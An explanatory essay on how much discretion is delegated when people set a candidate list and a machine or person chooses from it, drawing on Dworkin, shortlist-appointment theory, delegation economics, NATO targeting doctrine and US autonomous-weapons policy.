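# How much discretion is delegated when people supply the list and a machine chooses from it

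## Lists, selection and discretion

In many decisions that involve software, a person or an organisation sets the options and a machine picks among them. This arrangement is common in weapons, in hiring and on social media. It is reassuring that the machine can choose only what some human has already allowed, but how reassuring this should be varies a great deal. Sometimes the human who set the options has in effect made the decision, and the machine fills in a detail. In other cases the options differ so much that picking among them determines who gets a job or who dies.

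One example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target, enemy radar. After launch, according to the legal scholar Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the munition compares the emissions it detects with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human confirmation. In hiring, an employer may receive four hundred applications for one post and use software to choose twenty to pass to a recruiter. A social media user who follows three hundred accounts may see a few dozen posts, which a ranking system has chosen from the many more that those accounts published that day.

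### The terms

Four terms apply to all of these cases. The *candidate list* is the set of options available for selection. The *list-setter* is the person or body that decides what is on the list, and the *selector* is the person or machine that picks from it. The *selection rule* is the criteria or learned model that the selector uses to pick. Sari points out that to select, in the ordinary sense of the verb, requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision that prefers some and sets others aside. By that test, a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not select a target, however good its guidance, because its candidate list has only one entry.

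On a *named list*, the list-setter has identified every member individually, such as four particular vehicles or twelve particular applicants. A *category list* gives only a description, such as "enemy radar", and its members appear later. For a weapon, the description must be a *target profile*, the sensor characteristics by which the weapon recognises a member. The difference matters in law, and Sari argues from it that operators who send a weapon after a category cannot finish verifying the target before launch. The two kinds of list are also easy to confuse. A user who follows three hundred accounts has named every account, but has given only a category list of posts, namely whatever those accounts publish, because nobody had written the posts when the user pressed "follow".

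The Harpy counts as an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A *decision-support system* proposes, ranks or assesses options for a human who makes the final decision. Here the roles may be reversed, with the machine writing the list and a person approving it.

### Weak and strong discretion

A list-setter gives a selector *discretion*, which is room to choose by one's own judgement among the options that one's instructions allow. *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967) contains a well-known analysis of the word from legal philosophy. Dworkin was attacking H. L. A. Hart's view that judges have discretion wherever the legal rules don't settle a case, so he first had to explain what having discretion means. He compared it to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as the space that a surrounding belt of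 restrictions leaves open. One can therefore always ask what the restrictions are and who set them.

Dworkin's best-known illustration of discretion is about picking from a list. A lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The order sets a standard, but experience is hard to compare, so the sergeant has to use judgement in applying it. He has discretion in a weak sense. (Dworkin noted a further weak sense, in which officials have discretion because nobody can review or reverse their decision, as with an umpire's call.) If the lieutenant instead tells the sergeant to pick any five men he likes, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because the order sets no standard for choosing which five. People may still blame him for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but they cannot say that he disobeyed.

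The sergeant has the same platoon and could form the same number of patrols under both orders, but the orders differ in how much of the choice the lieutenant has already made.

A machine exercises discretion, in a functional sense, to the extent that its selection rule settles questions the list-setter's instructions left open, even though it has no judgement in the sense that a sergeant has. An employer who has software rank applicants by years of experience leaves the software little discretion. If the employer asks for the "best" applicants instead, Dworkin would presumably still call the discretion weak, because "best" is a standard of sorts. But a learned model derives the meaning of "best" from its training data, and the employer may never find out what that meaning is.

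*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) draws on Hart and Dworkin to measure discretion in choosing from a list of two. Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons in which an annotator, human or machine, marks one of two answers as better. For each written principle (say, "do not help with crime"), the researchers recorded +1 if it favoured one answer, −1 if it favoured the other and 0 if it favoured neither. If at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, there is consensus, and the annotator has no discretion. If two principles favour different answers, the annotator has what the researchers call meaningful discretion, because someone must decide which principle takes priority. If every principle scores 0, the discretion is unconstrained, so the annotator may choose either answer and no principle can explain the choice.

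Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public datasets and found that the principles conflicted in some 15 to 20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, human annotators still went against it surprisingly often, in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. The researchers call such picks arbitrary, which seems a little harsh. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers borrowed theirs from another project and had a language model judge which answer better fitted each principle. Some picks may look arbitrary only because the model made a mistake or the annotators applied a standard missing from the list. The more durable point is that a list-setter who tries to remove discretion by adding principles will leave fewer pairs without guidance but is likely to create more conflicts. Deleting or narrowing the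 controversial principles reduces conflict but can leave more pairs without guidance again.

The length of a list does not determine how much discretion the selector exercises over it. If an official draws one name fairly from a thousand, the draw involves no discretion, because nothing about the candidates influences the result. All the judgement lies with whoever decided to hold a lottery and whom to include. A learned model asked to pick the strongest of three finalists has a much shorter list, but it may be weighing career gaps against qualifications, or one style of writing against another, on terms that nobody at the company chose.

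### The power to set the alternatives

Political scientists have long held that the important power lies in drawing up the list. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He observed that political opponents, unlike college debate teams who accept the motion before they start, rarely agree on what the issues are, because power is at stake in defining them.

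Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the idea to challenge researchers who studied power by looking at who won when a community made a decision. That method misses every proposal that never came up. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they used "nondecision-making" to mean limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For example, a town council may vote freely on every item on its agenda, while a local factory's smoke is never put on the agenda. On this view, whoever sets the list can safely let someone else choose from it, because they have already removed the options that would have hurt them.

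On the opposing view, a long or varied list gives the power to whoever chooses from it. A panel that sends a minister three near-identical candidates has all but made the appointment, while one that sends thirty, from every faction, leaves most of the choice to the minister. The economists Salvador Barberà and Danilo Coelho have a formal theory of how a shortlist divides power between those who draw it up and those who choose from it. Bachrach and Baratz themselves raise a related doubt. A president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like can hardly claim power over Congress because they all pass. Similarly, list-setters who leave off only what the selector would never have picked have neither given up nor gained anything.

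The two thoughts are compatible, because the list-setter rules out everything outside the list and the selector decides among what is left. Which of them has more discretion depends on whether the excluded options had any chance of being chosen and how much the remaining ones differ.

Bachrach and Baratz's account of power needs one adjustment before it can be applied to machines. They hold that A has power over B only if their values conflict and B gives in for fear of a sanction, but a munition cannot fear a sanction. The power that matters in a divided decision is power over the people it affects, such as applicants or nearby civilians. Three dimensions that Bachrach and Baratz take from earlier writers help describe this power: its scope (the range of values it touches), its weight (how deeply it affects those values) and its domain (how many people it reaches). Its weight can be enormous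 even when the list has only two options.

### Why counting options is not enough

The simplest measure of how much discretion a list leaves is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. If the selector picks one option out of *n*, that is log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is a single choice between two possibilities. A list with one entry leaves 0 bits, a list of three leaves 1.58, and a list of a thousand leaves just under 10. When the selector picks several options at once, the outcomes are the possible combinations. A sergeant who takes five men from a platoon of thirty can form 142,506 patrols, which is about 17.1 bits of discretion.

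The figure in that example is 17.1 bits whether the lieutenant asked for the five most experienced men or for any five, which is a weakness of the measure. It can be refined to account for what the list-setter expects. If the list-setter gives option *i* a probability *pᵢ*, the uncertainty about the pick is the entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. Entropy equals log₂ *n* when all the options seem equally likely and zero when the list-setter is sure of the outcome. A commander who is 90% confident which of three targets a munition will hit, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, faces about 0.57 bits of uncertainty instead of 1.58. But entropy measures surprise rather than discretion, since a fair lottery has the highest possible entropy for a list of its length and exercises no discretion.

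The more serious flaw is that neither version accounts for what the options are. Suppose two commanders each list three lawful targets. The expected civilian deaths are 2, 2 and 3 on one list, and 0, 5 and 60 on the other. Each list allows 1.58 bits of choice. The table adds a third list, of 64 similar trucks in an empty desert.

| Candidate list | Expected civilian deaths | Bits of choice | Gap between best and worst pick | Average under a fair lottery |
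|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar targets | 2, 2, 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Three dissimilar targets | 0, 5, 60 | 1.58 | 60 | 21.7 |
| 64 desert trucks | 0 each | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The missing quantity is the *spread of the list*, meaning how much the options differ morally. On the first list, the commander has already fixed the number of expected civilian deaths to within one, so the selector can do little to change it. On the second, nearly everything that matters morally depends on which option the selector picks. The list of trucks has the most options, but the choice among them makes no meaningful difference to civilians.

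The targets on the second list can all be lawful and still differ widely in expected civilian deaths. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so a target with 60 expected civilian deaths can be lawful only if it has great military value. A selector that ranks lawful targets by military value will therefore tend to choose that target, while one that minimises civilian deaths will choose the target with no expected deaths. If the commander orders a lottery instead, no selector exercises discretion, and the commander has knowingly accepted a one-in-three chance of the worst result.

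Spread is also hard to measure. It depends on which differences one counts, since two targets with the same expected deaths may differ in whether destroying them cuts off a town's water. The numbers are estimates, and for a category list they may not exist when the list-setter writes the description, because nobody yet knows which members of the category the weapon will find or who will be near them.

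### A chain of narrowing lists

Military forces usually choose targets through several rounds of listing and selection. NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, sets out a six-phase cycle that narrows a large pool of possible targets. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, first approves broad target sets. Nations, component commands and other organisations then submit entities to the candidate target list, and staff gather intelligence on them. A validation board checks each entity against the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and international law, and moves those that pass to the joint target list, some with restrictions. Protected sites go on a separate no-strike list. Staff next work out what means could achieve the desired effect and what collateral damage would follow. The commander then ranks and approves targets for the joint prioritized target list,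 which amounts to a formal order to engage. As a final check before striking, the unit must positively identify the target, which means being reasonably certain from its function and location that it is a valid military objective. The sixth phase is an assessment of the results, which can lead to targets coming off the list or to further strikes.

In this chain, each body's selection becomes the next body's candidate list, so most participants both select from a list and set one. NATO uses "candidate target list" only for the earliest list, but here every list in the chain counts as a candidate list. Sari finds automated tools in use at every stage from discovery to execution, though no existing system runs the whole process. Some of these tools inform decisions in which the operator still has a real choice, while others may leave the operator little to do except confirm. When a target turns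 up too late for the full cycle, staff apply the same criteria faster and less formally, which leaves less time to check a machine's suggestion.

### Four questions for any case

A list can name specific items or describe a type of item. Someone who names four vehicles could have looked at each and struck one off, whereas someone who describes a type of vehicle has approved the description and has to trust that whatever later fits it is what they had in mind.

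How much discretion a list leaves to the machine depends partly on how much the options differ in quality. A strange selection rule can do little damage when the options are all about equally good or bad, but when they differ widely, even a short list of lawful or qualified candidates leaves the main decision to the selector.

How much discretion is delegated depends partly on whether the list-setter could predict the machine's choice. A commander who knows that a munition always targets the largest vehicle in a group has nearly chosen the vehicle by choosing the group. That knowledge may come from a published rule or from long experience with the system. Without it, the list-setter has approved a range of outcomes, including the worst.

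The machine's discretion depends partly on whether anyone can refuse or correct its pick afterwards. Dworkin makes this point about an umpire, whose call stands because nobody may reverse it. A recruiter can go back to an application that the software ranked low, if they think to look, and a user can scroll further or visit an account directly. Nobody can undo a warhead's impact, so any refusal has to come earlier, from a person with enough time and information to say no.

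## Appointing one person from a shortlist

People divided decisions this way long before machines could choose for them, most often to fill a post. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2004) describes the general method, in which a committee votes to choose *k* candidates from everyone eligible, and one person from outside the committee appoints one of the *k*. The list-setter and the selector are both people, the list names every candidate, and only one candidate gets the job, so it is possible to calculate how much power each side has.

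### Shortlists in use

At the start of the sixth century, the clergy and leading citizens in parts of eastern Europe chose three names, and the archbishop picked a bishop from among them. The Catholic Church still uses lists of three. In Ireland, each canon and parish priest votes for three candidates, and the top three go to the Pope, who may consult further instead of accepting one. In most Brazilian states, the public prosecutors vote for three names and the governor appoints one as prosecutor-general. Chile's Supreme Court proposes five names for a vacancy on the court, the president chooses one, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve.

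According to Programa Reformas a la Justicia UC's *Observatorio Legislativo Edición Especial Gobierno Judicial* (2026), a constitutional reform still before the Chilean Senate in June 2026 would create a judicial appointments council. The council would write the lists from which the president chooses. Larrain, in *Comentarios al Proyecto de Ley sobre Nombramientos Judiciales*, describes a provision that would treat the first name on the list as the president's choice if the president took more than ten days to choose. The council would gain some influence through the order of the names, even though the list stayed the same length, but only over a president who was slow or preferred not to choose openly.

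The US federal civil service used a "rule of three" based on scores instead of votes. Examiners scored each applicant, and the hiring manager had to choose from the top three. Barberà and Coelho treat this as a variant with a neutral list-setter, since examiners are not supposed to care who gets the job. The practice dated from the presidency of Ulysses S. Grant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Ending 19th Century Federal Hiring Rule* (2025). Congress abolished it in the defence authorisation act for 2019, but the Office of Personnel Management did not bring the replacement rule into effect until November 2025.

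The replacement is the "rule of many". OPM's *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025) allows an agency to refer any sufficient number of top-scoring applicants, with a minimum of three. The agency can set the length of the list by a cut-off score based on job analysis or business necessity, a fixed number of names, or a fixed percentage. It must decide before it announces the vacancy. Otherwise an official could move the cut-off after seeing the scores to let in or shut out a particular person. One organisation asked OPM to also prevent the people who score applications from knowing how many applicants would reach an interview. OPM declined to add more process and pointed to its audits.

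Agencies may instead use category rating, which sorts applicants into broad groups and treats everyone in a group as equally qualified. OPM recommends numerical ranking where an agency needs to tell a 97 from a 96, and category rating where it doesn't. An agency that chooses category rating is in effect judging that applicants in the top group differ little. If that judgement is wrong, the agency gives the manager a bigger decision than it meant to.

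### Four candidates and two people

Barberà and Coelho's simplest example has four candidates, one list-setter and one selector. From best to worst, the list-setter ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and the selector ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*. Each knows the other's ranking, and the selector always chooses its favourite from the list it receives.

| Length of list (*k*) | Best list for the list-setter | Who gets the job | Who gets the job if *d* does not stand |
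|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| 2 | *a*, *d* | *a* | *b* |
| 3 | *a*, *b*, *d* | *b* | *c* |
| 4 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *c* | – |

If the list must have two names, the list-setter pairs *a* with *d* and gets *a*, its first choice, because the selector would choose *b* or *c* over *a*. If the list must have three names, it has to include *b* or *c*, so the list-setter leaves out *c* and gets *b*. The selector gets *c* only when the list includes everyone.

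The list-setter benefits when *d* stands, even though nobody wants *d*. If only *a*, *b* and *c* stand, the list-setter has no harmless candidate for the second place on the list, and the result for lists of two and three moves one step towards the selector's preference. The rule counts names regardless of quality, so a list-setter has a reason to recruit hopeless candidates. Barberà and Coelho mention near-copies of existing candidates as another way to manipulate the rule.

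The selector's *k*−1 least favourite candidates can never win from a list of *k*, because the winner must be someone the selector prefers to the *k*−1 others on the list. The list-setter can secure any other candidate by listing that candidate with *k*−1 people the selector likes less. The result is the same as if the selector had vetoed its *k*−1 least favourite candidates and the list-setter had then appointed its own favourite from the rest. In the example, when *k* = 2, the selector's one veto removes *d*, whom the list-setter would not have appointed anyway, and the list-setter gets *a*. When *k* = 3, the vetoes remove *d* and *a*, and the list-setter gets *b*.

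A selector who could choose where to use its vetoes would do better. With one veto it would strike out *a*, and the list-setter would settle for *b*. The selector can get a similar result under the rule of *k* names if it can make threats. It might announce that it will appoint *d* if it receives the list *a*, *d*. A list-setter who believes this will send *a*, *b* instead, and the selector will appoint *b*. Barberà and Coelho show that, with threats allowed, either *a* or *b* can win with a list of two, and either *b* or *c* with a list of three. They also find that the rule of *k* names then has the same stable outcomes as a rule that gives the selector *k*−1 vetoes, where "stable" means that no person or group could gain by changing plans. In a single appointment the threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the selector too. It is more plausible when the two sides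 will deal with each other for years, as a president and a university might.

### What it is worth to predict the selector

Barberà and Coelho (2013), in *Balancing the Power to Appoint Officers*, extend the example to any number of candidates *c*. They measure how well each side does by the rank it gives the winner, where 1 is its favourite, and assume the two rankings are random and independent. The vetoes leave the selector's top *c*−*k*+1 candidates, who are a random sample of all the candidates in the list-setter's ranking. The list-setter gets its favourite among them, whose expected rank in its own ranking is (*c*+1)/(*c*−*k*+2). Each of them is equally likely to win, so the winner's expected rank in the selector's ranking is (*c*−*k*+2)/2.

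When the list-setter names three of ten candidates and the selector appoints one of them, the winner's expected rank is 1.2 among the list-setter's preferences and 4.5 among the selector's, where 1 is the first choice. A random choice from all ten would give the selector an expected rank of 5.5. The selector therefore has only slightly more influence than chance would give, although the law may describe the appointment as the selector's decision. The two sides have roughly equal influence only when the list has seven names, which gives expected ranks of 2.2 and 2.5.

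In Barberà and Coelho's calculation, the fairest list always includes at least half of the candidates, which they find "a bit disturbing" because real lists tend to be short. One reason may be that real list-setters know less than the calculation assumes. In a second version, the list-setter knows nothing of the selector's ranking and lists its own top *k* of the *c* candidates. The chosen candidate's expected rank is then (*k*+1)/2 in the list-setter's ranking, the average rank of the names listed, and (*c*+1)/(*k*+1) in the selector's.

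| Names on the list, out of ten | List-setter, informed | Selector, facing an informed list-setter | List-setter, uninformed | Selector, facing an uninformed list-setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The even point now falls between three and four names, so the popular list of three looks much more sensible. Barberà and Coelho treat complete knowledge and complete ignorance as the two extremes, so with ten candidates the fair length is four to seven names.

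Predicting the selector's choice matters as much as the length of the list. With three names, knowing the selector's ranking improves the list-setter's expected result from 2.0 to 1.2, while cutting the list to two names without that knowledge would improve it only to 1.5. The knowledge helps only when the two rankings partly agree. If they are identical, both sides get their favourite anyway. If they are exactly opposite, the selector takes the list-setter's *k*th choice from a list of *k* names, whether or not the list-setter predicted this. Otherwise, a list-setter who knows which of their preferred candidates the selector can tolerate can build the list around them.

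### Divided committees and Brazil's rectors

Most lists come from committees. When members disagree, the list depends heavily on how many candidates each member may vote for. Barberà and Coelho calculate what share of the committee a group needs to guarantee one name a place on the list, and what share it needs to fill the whole list. If each member votes for *v* candidates and the list has *k* names, these shares are *v*/(*k*+*v*) and *k*/(*k*+*v*), apart from small adjustments for rounding and ties.

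| Post | Names on the list | Votes per member | Share needed to secure one name | Share needed to control the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish bishops, most Brazilian state prosecutors-general | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Chilean courts of justice | 3 | 2 | 40% | 60% |
| Chilean Supreme Court | 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Rectors of Brazilian federal universities, until 2026 | 3 | 1 | 25% | 75% |

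So a bare majority of Irish priests can fill all three places on the shortlist with its preferred candidates. In a Brazilian university, a faction with just over a quarter of the votes could get its own candidate onto the president's shortlist, however everyone else voted.

A divided committee usually helps the selector, because a minority can put forward names that the majority would have kept off the list. Barberà and Coelho consider a committee of seven with ten candidates, in which a minority ranks the candidates in the opposite order to the majority. When all seven members agree, a list of seven names gives the most even split between the selector and the average member. When one member dissents, a list of six does. When two dissent, the most even split comes from a list of two names with one vote per member, because the majority of five cannot be sure of choosing both names.

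A longer list can also leave the selector worse off. In another of their examples, two members of a committee of three rank four candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, the third ranks them *w*, *z*, *y*, *x*, and the selector's order is *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*. Each member has one vote. If the list has one name, the two members who agree elect *x*, the selector's second choice. If it has two names and they both vote for *x*, the third member can add *w*, and the selector will appoint *w*, their last choice. So they vote for *y* and *z* instead and win both places on a tie-break. The selector then appoints *y*, its third choice, which is a worse result for it than the one-name list, where it had no choice.

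Brazil recently had a long argument about what a university commits itself to when it submits a list of three candidates. The law let the president choose any of the three, but for more than twenty years presidents had by convention appointed whoever came first. Jair Bolsonaro abandoned the convention after becoming president in 2019. Of his first twelve appointments to federal universities, six went to people who had not topped their lists, according to Brasil de Fato's *Andifes não se pode confundir reitor com gerente de banco* (2019). ADUFPB (2026), a lecturers' union that campaigned for the winner's right to the post, says the government used this loophole to appoint its allies. A university that had expected the convention to hold would have had little reason to worry about who came second or third.

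The dispute reached the Supreme Court, where Justice Edson Fachin voted to make the president appoint the first name on each list. Nunes Marques (2021) disagreed in his written vote, *Voto vogal*. He argued that universities exercise their autonomy when they compose the list, so any of the three names must be a sound and safe choice. He also argued that the list would have no purpose if the president had to take the first name.

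The claim that all three names are sound depends on how they got on the list. It would be fairly convincing if a majority had to approve each one, as the prosecutors' system allows. But when each member has a single vote, a place on the list shows only that some faction, perhaps a quarter of the members, wanted the candidate, and the rest of the university may have thought the candidate would be a disaster.

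A shortlist is pointless if the president must always appoint the first person on it, and in 2026 Brazil's legislature abolished the one used for university rectors. Under the text from the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados (2026), lecturers, staff and students elect a rector and vice-rector directly. The university then sends the president only the winning pair's names.

### Delegating to someone who knows more

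In all these cases, the selector has different tastes from whoever set the list and no better information. But people often hand over a choice because someone else knows more. A health service relies on doctors because they examine the patients, although a doctor who earns more from expensive procedures may recommend too many of them.

Economists call this the delegation problem, and it goes back to Bengt Holmström's thesis of 1978. A principal sets the list of permitted decisions, and an agent observes the facts and picks from it. The principal cannot pay the agent more for deciding well, so the list is the only means of control. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, recount Holmström's finding that the agent should get more discretion the more closely the two sides' preferences align. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterise the best permitted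 set and show that it is a single unbroken range when preferences are close enough.

Suppose head office must decide how much to invest in a new market. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1 million. The local manager can see θ but always wants to spend a fixed amount *b* more than θ. All amounts are in millions of pounds, and head office's loss is the square of the difference between the actual investment and θ.

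If head office fixes the investment at the midpoint, 0.5, its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the manager spend any amount, including more than £1 million, the manager always overspends by *b* and the loss is *b*². When *b* is 0.25, the loss is 0.0625, so head office does better with a manager who always overspends by £250,000 than with a fixed budget.

A cap does better still. Under a cap *h*, the manager spends θ+*b* when that is allowed and *h* otherwise. The expected loss is *b*²(*h*−*b*) + [*b*³ + (1−*h*)³]/3, where the first term covers the cases in which the manager spends what they want and the second covers those in which the cap stops them. As *h* rises, the loss changes at a rate of *b*² − (1−*h*)², which is zero at the best cap, *h* = 1−*b*. The loss under that cap is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. For *b* = 0.25, the cap is £750,000 and the loss is about 0.042. The typical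 error, found by taking the square root of the loss, is about £204,000, compared with £250,000 with full freedom and £289,000 with none.

The cap sometimes rules out investments that head office would want. If the right amount is £950,000, the manager can spend only £750,000. But the cap takes effect whenever the right amount is above £500,000, and the average right amount in those cases is £750,000. Head office loses something on the biggest opportunities but saves more on the middling ones, where the manager would have overspent. It leaves £900,000 off the list because it cannot trust the manager to spend that much only when that is the right amount. This differs from the reasons in the appointment examples, where the committee leaves off *c* because it would rather have someone else.

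The cap falls as the bias grows. At *b* = 0.5 it reaches £500,000, and the manager always spends up to it, so no discretion remains.

### Unknown odds and separate options

To set the cap, head office needed to know how likely each value of θ was. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who doesn't know these probabilities and wants to minimize the worst-case loss. If a fixed list lets the decision respond to the agent's information, there is some situation in which the agent gets exactly what it wants and the principal loses the full *b*². The cap therefore offers no better guarantee than full freedom, and for a bias above 0.5 the principal does best to fix the decision in advance.

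The principal can improve on this by choosing the list at random. When *b* = 0.5, the best fixed list has a worst-case loss of 0.25. In an example from He and colleagues, head office sets the investment at £250,000 with probability one-third, and otherwise lets the manager choose any amount from £500,000 to £1 million. The first option does well when the right amount is low and the second does well when it is high, so the worst-case expected loss falls to 0.1875.

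The best rule has a default that is always available, a gap just above it, and sometimes a higher range with random limits. For the same bias, the default is about £408,000, and the manager can never spend between that and about £592,000. A manager who could go slightly above the default would always do so, but the gap makes leaving the default worthwhile only for a manager who wants a much bigger project. The worst-case loss falls to about 0.166. For *b* = 0.25, however, the improvement is small, from 0.0625 to about 0.059, and a firm may reasonably decide that drawing budgets by lot is not worth the trouble.

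Many lists consist of separate options with no natural order, unlike amounts of money. In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) give each option a value, which both sides share but only the agent can see, and a known bias, which is how much the agent likes the option beyond that value. For instance, an operator choosing a machine for the firm knows which model works best but doesn't have to pay for it. Finding the best list is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case as the number of options grows. But if the values are independent, the firm can simply allow every option whose bias is below some threshold (here, a price limit) and be sure of at least a third of what the best list would achieve.

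Even the best list may give the principal a poor result. Khodabakhsh and colleagues describe *n* options, each of which has a one-in-*n* chance of being worth almost 1 and is otherwise worthless. The agent's bias towards each option exceeds its bias towards the one before by more than any possible difference in value, so it picks the last option on any list, regardless of what it knows about the values. With ten options, the principal gets about 0.1 on average from any list, including a list of one, while someone who could see the values would get about 0.65.

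The result changes if the principal can check the pick before accepting it. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a proof by Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg (2018) that a principal who can verify a proposed option's value, and commits in advance to accept only proposals above a threshold, can get at least half of what full information would give. The right to refuse a bad pick can therefore help the principal far more than careful preparation of the list. The principal must be able to check one option, even when checking all of them isn't feasible.

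### When the selector is a machine

These results assume that the selector has stable preferences and, in most versions, that the list-setter knows them. A machine has a selection rule instead. In some ways this rule is easier to learn than a president's preferences, since an employer can run screening software on last year's applications and see whom it picks. But a learned model may rank the same two people differently after an update or a change in the layout of their CVs, and last year's test would then be a poor guide to its choices. The delegation models also assume that the direction of the bias is known. Even He and colleagues, who allow its size to be uncertain, assume that the agent never wants less than the principal does. A cap is little help against software that overrates some applicants and underrates others in unknown ways.

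The calculation for an uninformed list-setter holds up better. If the machine's choices are unrelated to the list-setter's ranking, the list-setter can still expect the average of what it listed, and whatever rule the machine follows, the list-setter cannot get anything worse than its *k*th choice. Someone who cannot predict the machine should therefore give most attention to the worst entry on the list. This rules out padding, because putting *d* next to *a* made sense only when the selector was certain to reject *d*. Padding also requires a list that names its entries, since nobody can add a particular decoy to a description.

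Threats are more believable when a machine makes the choice. A president who pledges to appoint *d* out of spite may not go through with it, but a programmer can write software that carries out the threat and show the list-setter the code. The power then belongs to whoever writes the selection rule, a third party that a two-person model leaves out.

An appointment is also a single pick. Software that advances twenty applicants out of four hundred is choosing a group, and the twenty best individuals may not make the best group if they all have the same strengths. Decoys become risky when there are two posts to fill, because if only *a* and *d* are on the list, *d* gets a job. And an employer may apply the same rule to every vacancy, so that a bias too small to notice in one appointment affects hundreds.

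Finally, a human selector can be held to account. Bolsonaro's critics could count the appointments, name the president responsible, challenge him in court and campaign for a new law. Nobody can hold a program to account in this way, so responsibility for its pick has to fall on the people who set the list, those who wrote the selection rule and those who decided to use it. The formulas measure how much each side likes the winner but leave out who must answer for the choice. A list-setter who must answer for a machine's pick has reason to keep the list shorter, or its members more alike, than the formulas imply.

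## Weapons that choose within a target group picked by an operator

Military commanders also let machines choose from a list, and they may know the targets on it only as a group. An officer may order an attack on a particular convoy and let the munitions choose which vehicles to hit. United States policy treats that officer as having selected the targets.

The policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and the department last updated it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flow chart for officials and a new working group.

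### Selecting a group counts as selecting the targets

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after activation, even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A specific target group is a discrete group of potential targets. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. The group resembles a named list because the operator has picked something that exists at a known time and place. But the operator need not have identified each member, and may not know how many there are.

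The directive defines target selection as the identification of "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", so an operator who picks out a formation has finished selecting before any weapon chooses a tank. In the ordinary sense of "select" that Sari describes, a munition that attacks the third tank instead of the seventh does select, because it has alternatives and a way of choosing between them, but under the directive it only engages. A semi-autonomous weapon may also identify potential targets, rank those an operator has selected and time its own fire. When four warheads approach twelve tanks, the ranking determines which four crews come under attack.

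The Pentagon's definition depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so the same hardware can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Noah Tan gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril, which can carry out an entire mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each engagement, so the drone operates as a semi-autonomous weapon.

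Intended use matters just as much for munitions that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a weapon flies to an area, switches on its seeker and homes in on something it finds there. The directive counts it as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the targets an operator selected. The directive sets no minimum probability, and the highest a crew can achieve on a crowded road may be low.

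### What the label decides

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and that how it selects targets accounts for risks to everything other than the targets. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon.

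| Weapon, as the military intends to use it | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases or crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks, with only materiel as targets | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with only materiel as targets | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | No |
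| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that also has a semi-autonomous mode | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| An approved autonomous weapon with substantially different algorithms, missions, environments or targets | Yes, both reviews again |

When officials classify a weapon as semi-autonomous, they must document the decision, and the military service must still test the weapon realistically and obtain a legal review. But senior officials do not have to review how the munition chooses targets within a group. This exemption applies only when commanders use the weapon as intended. They may fire it at a formation a pilot has picked out, but they need senior approval to fire it at whatever tanks may be in the next valley, even though the munition does much the same thing in both cases.

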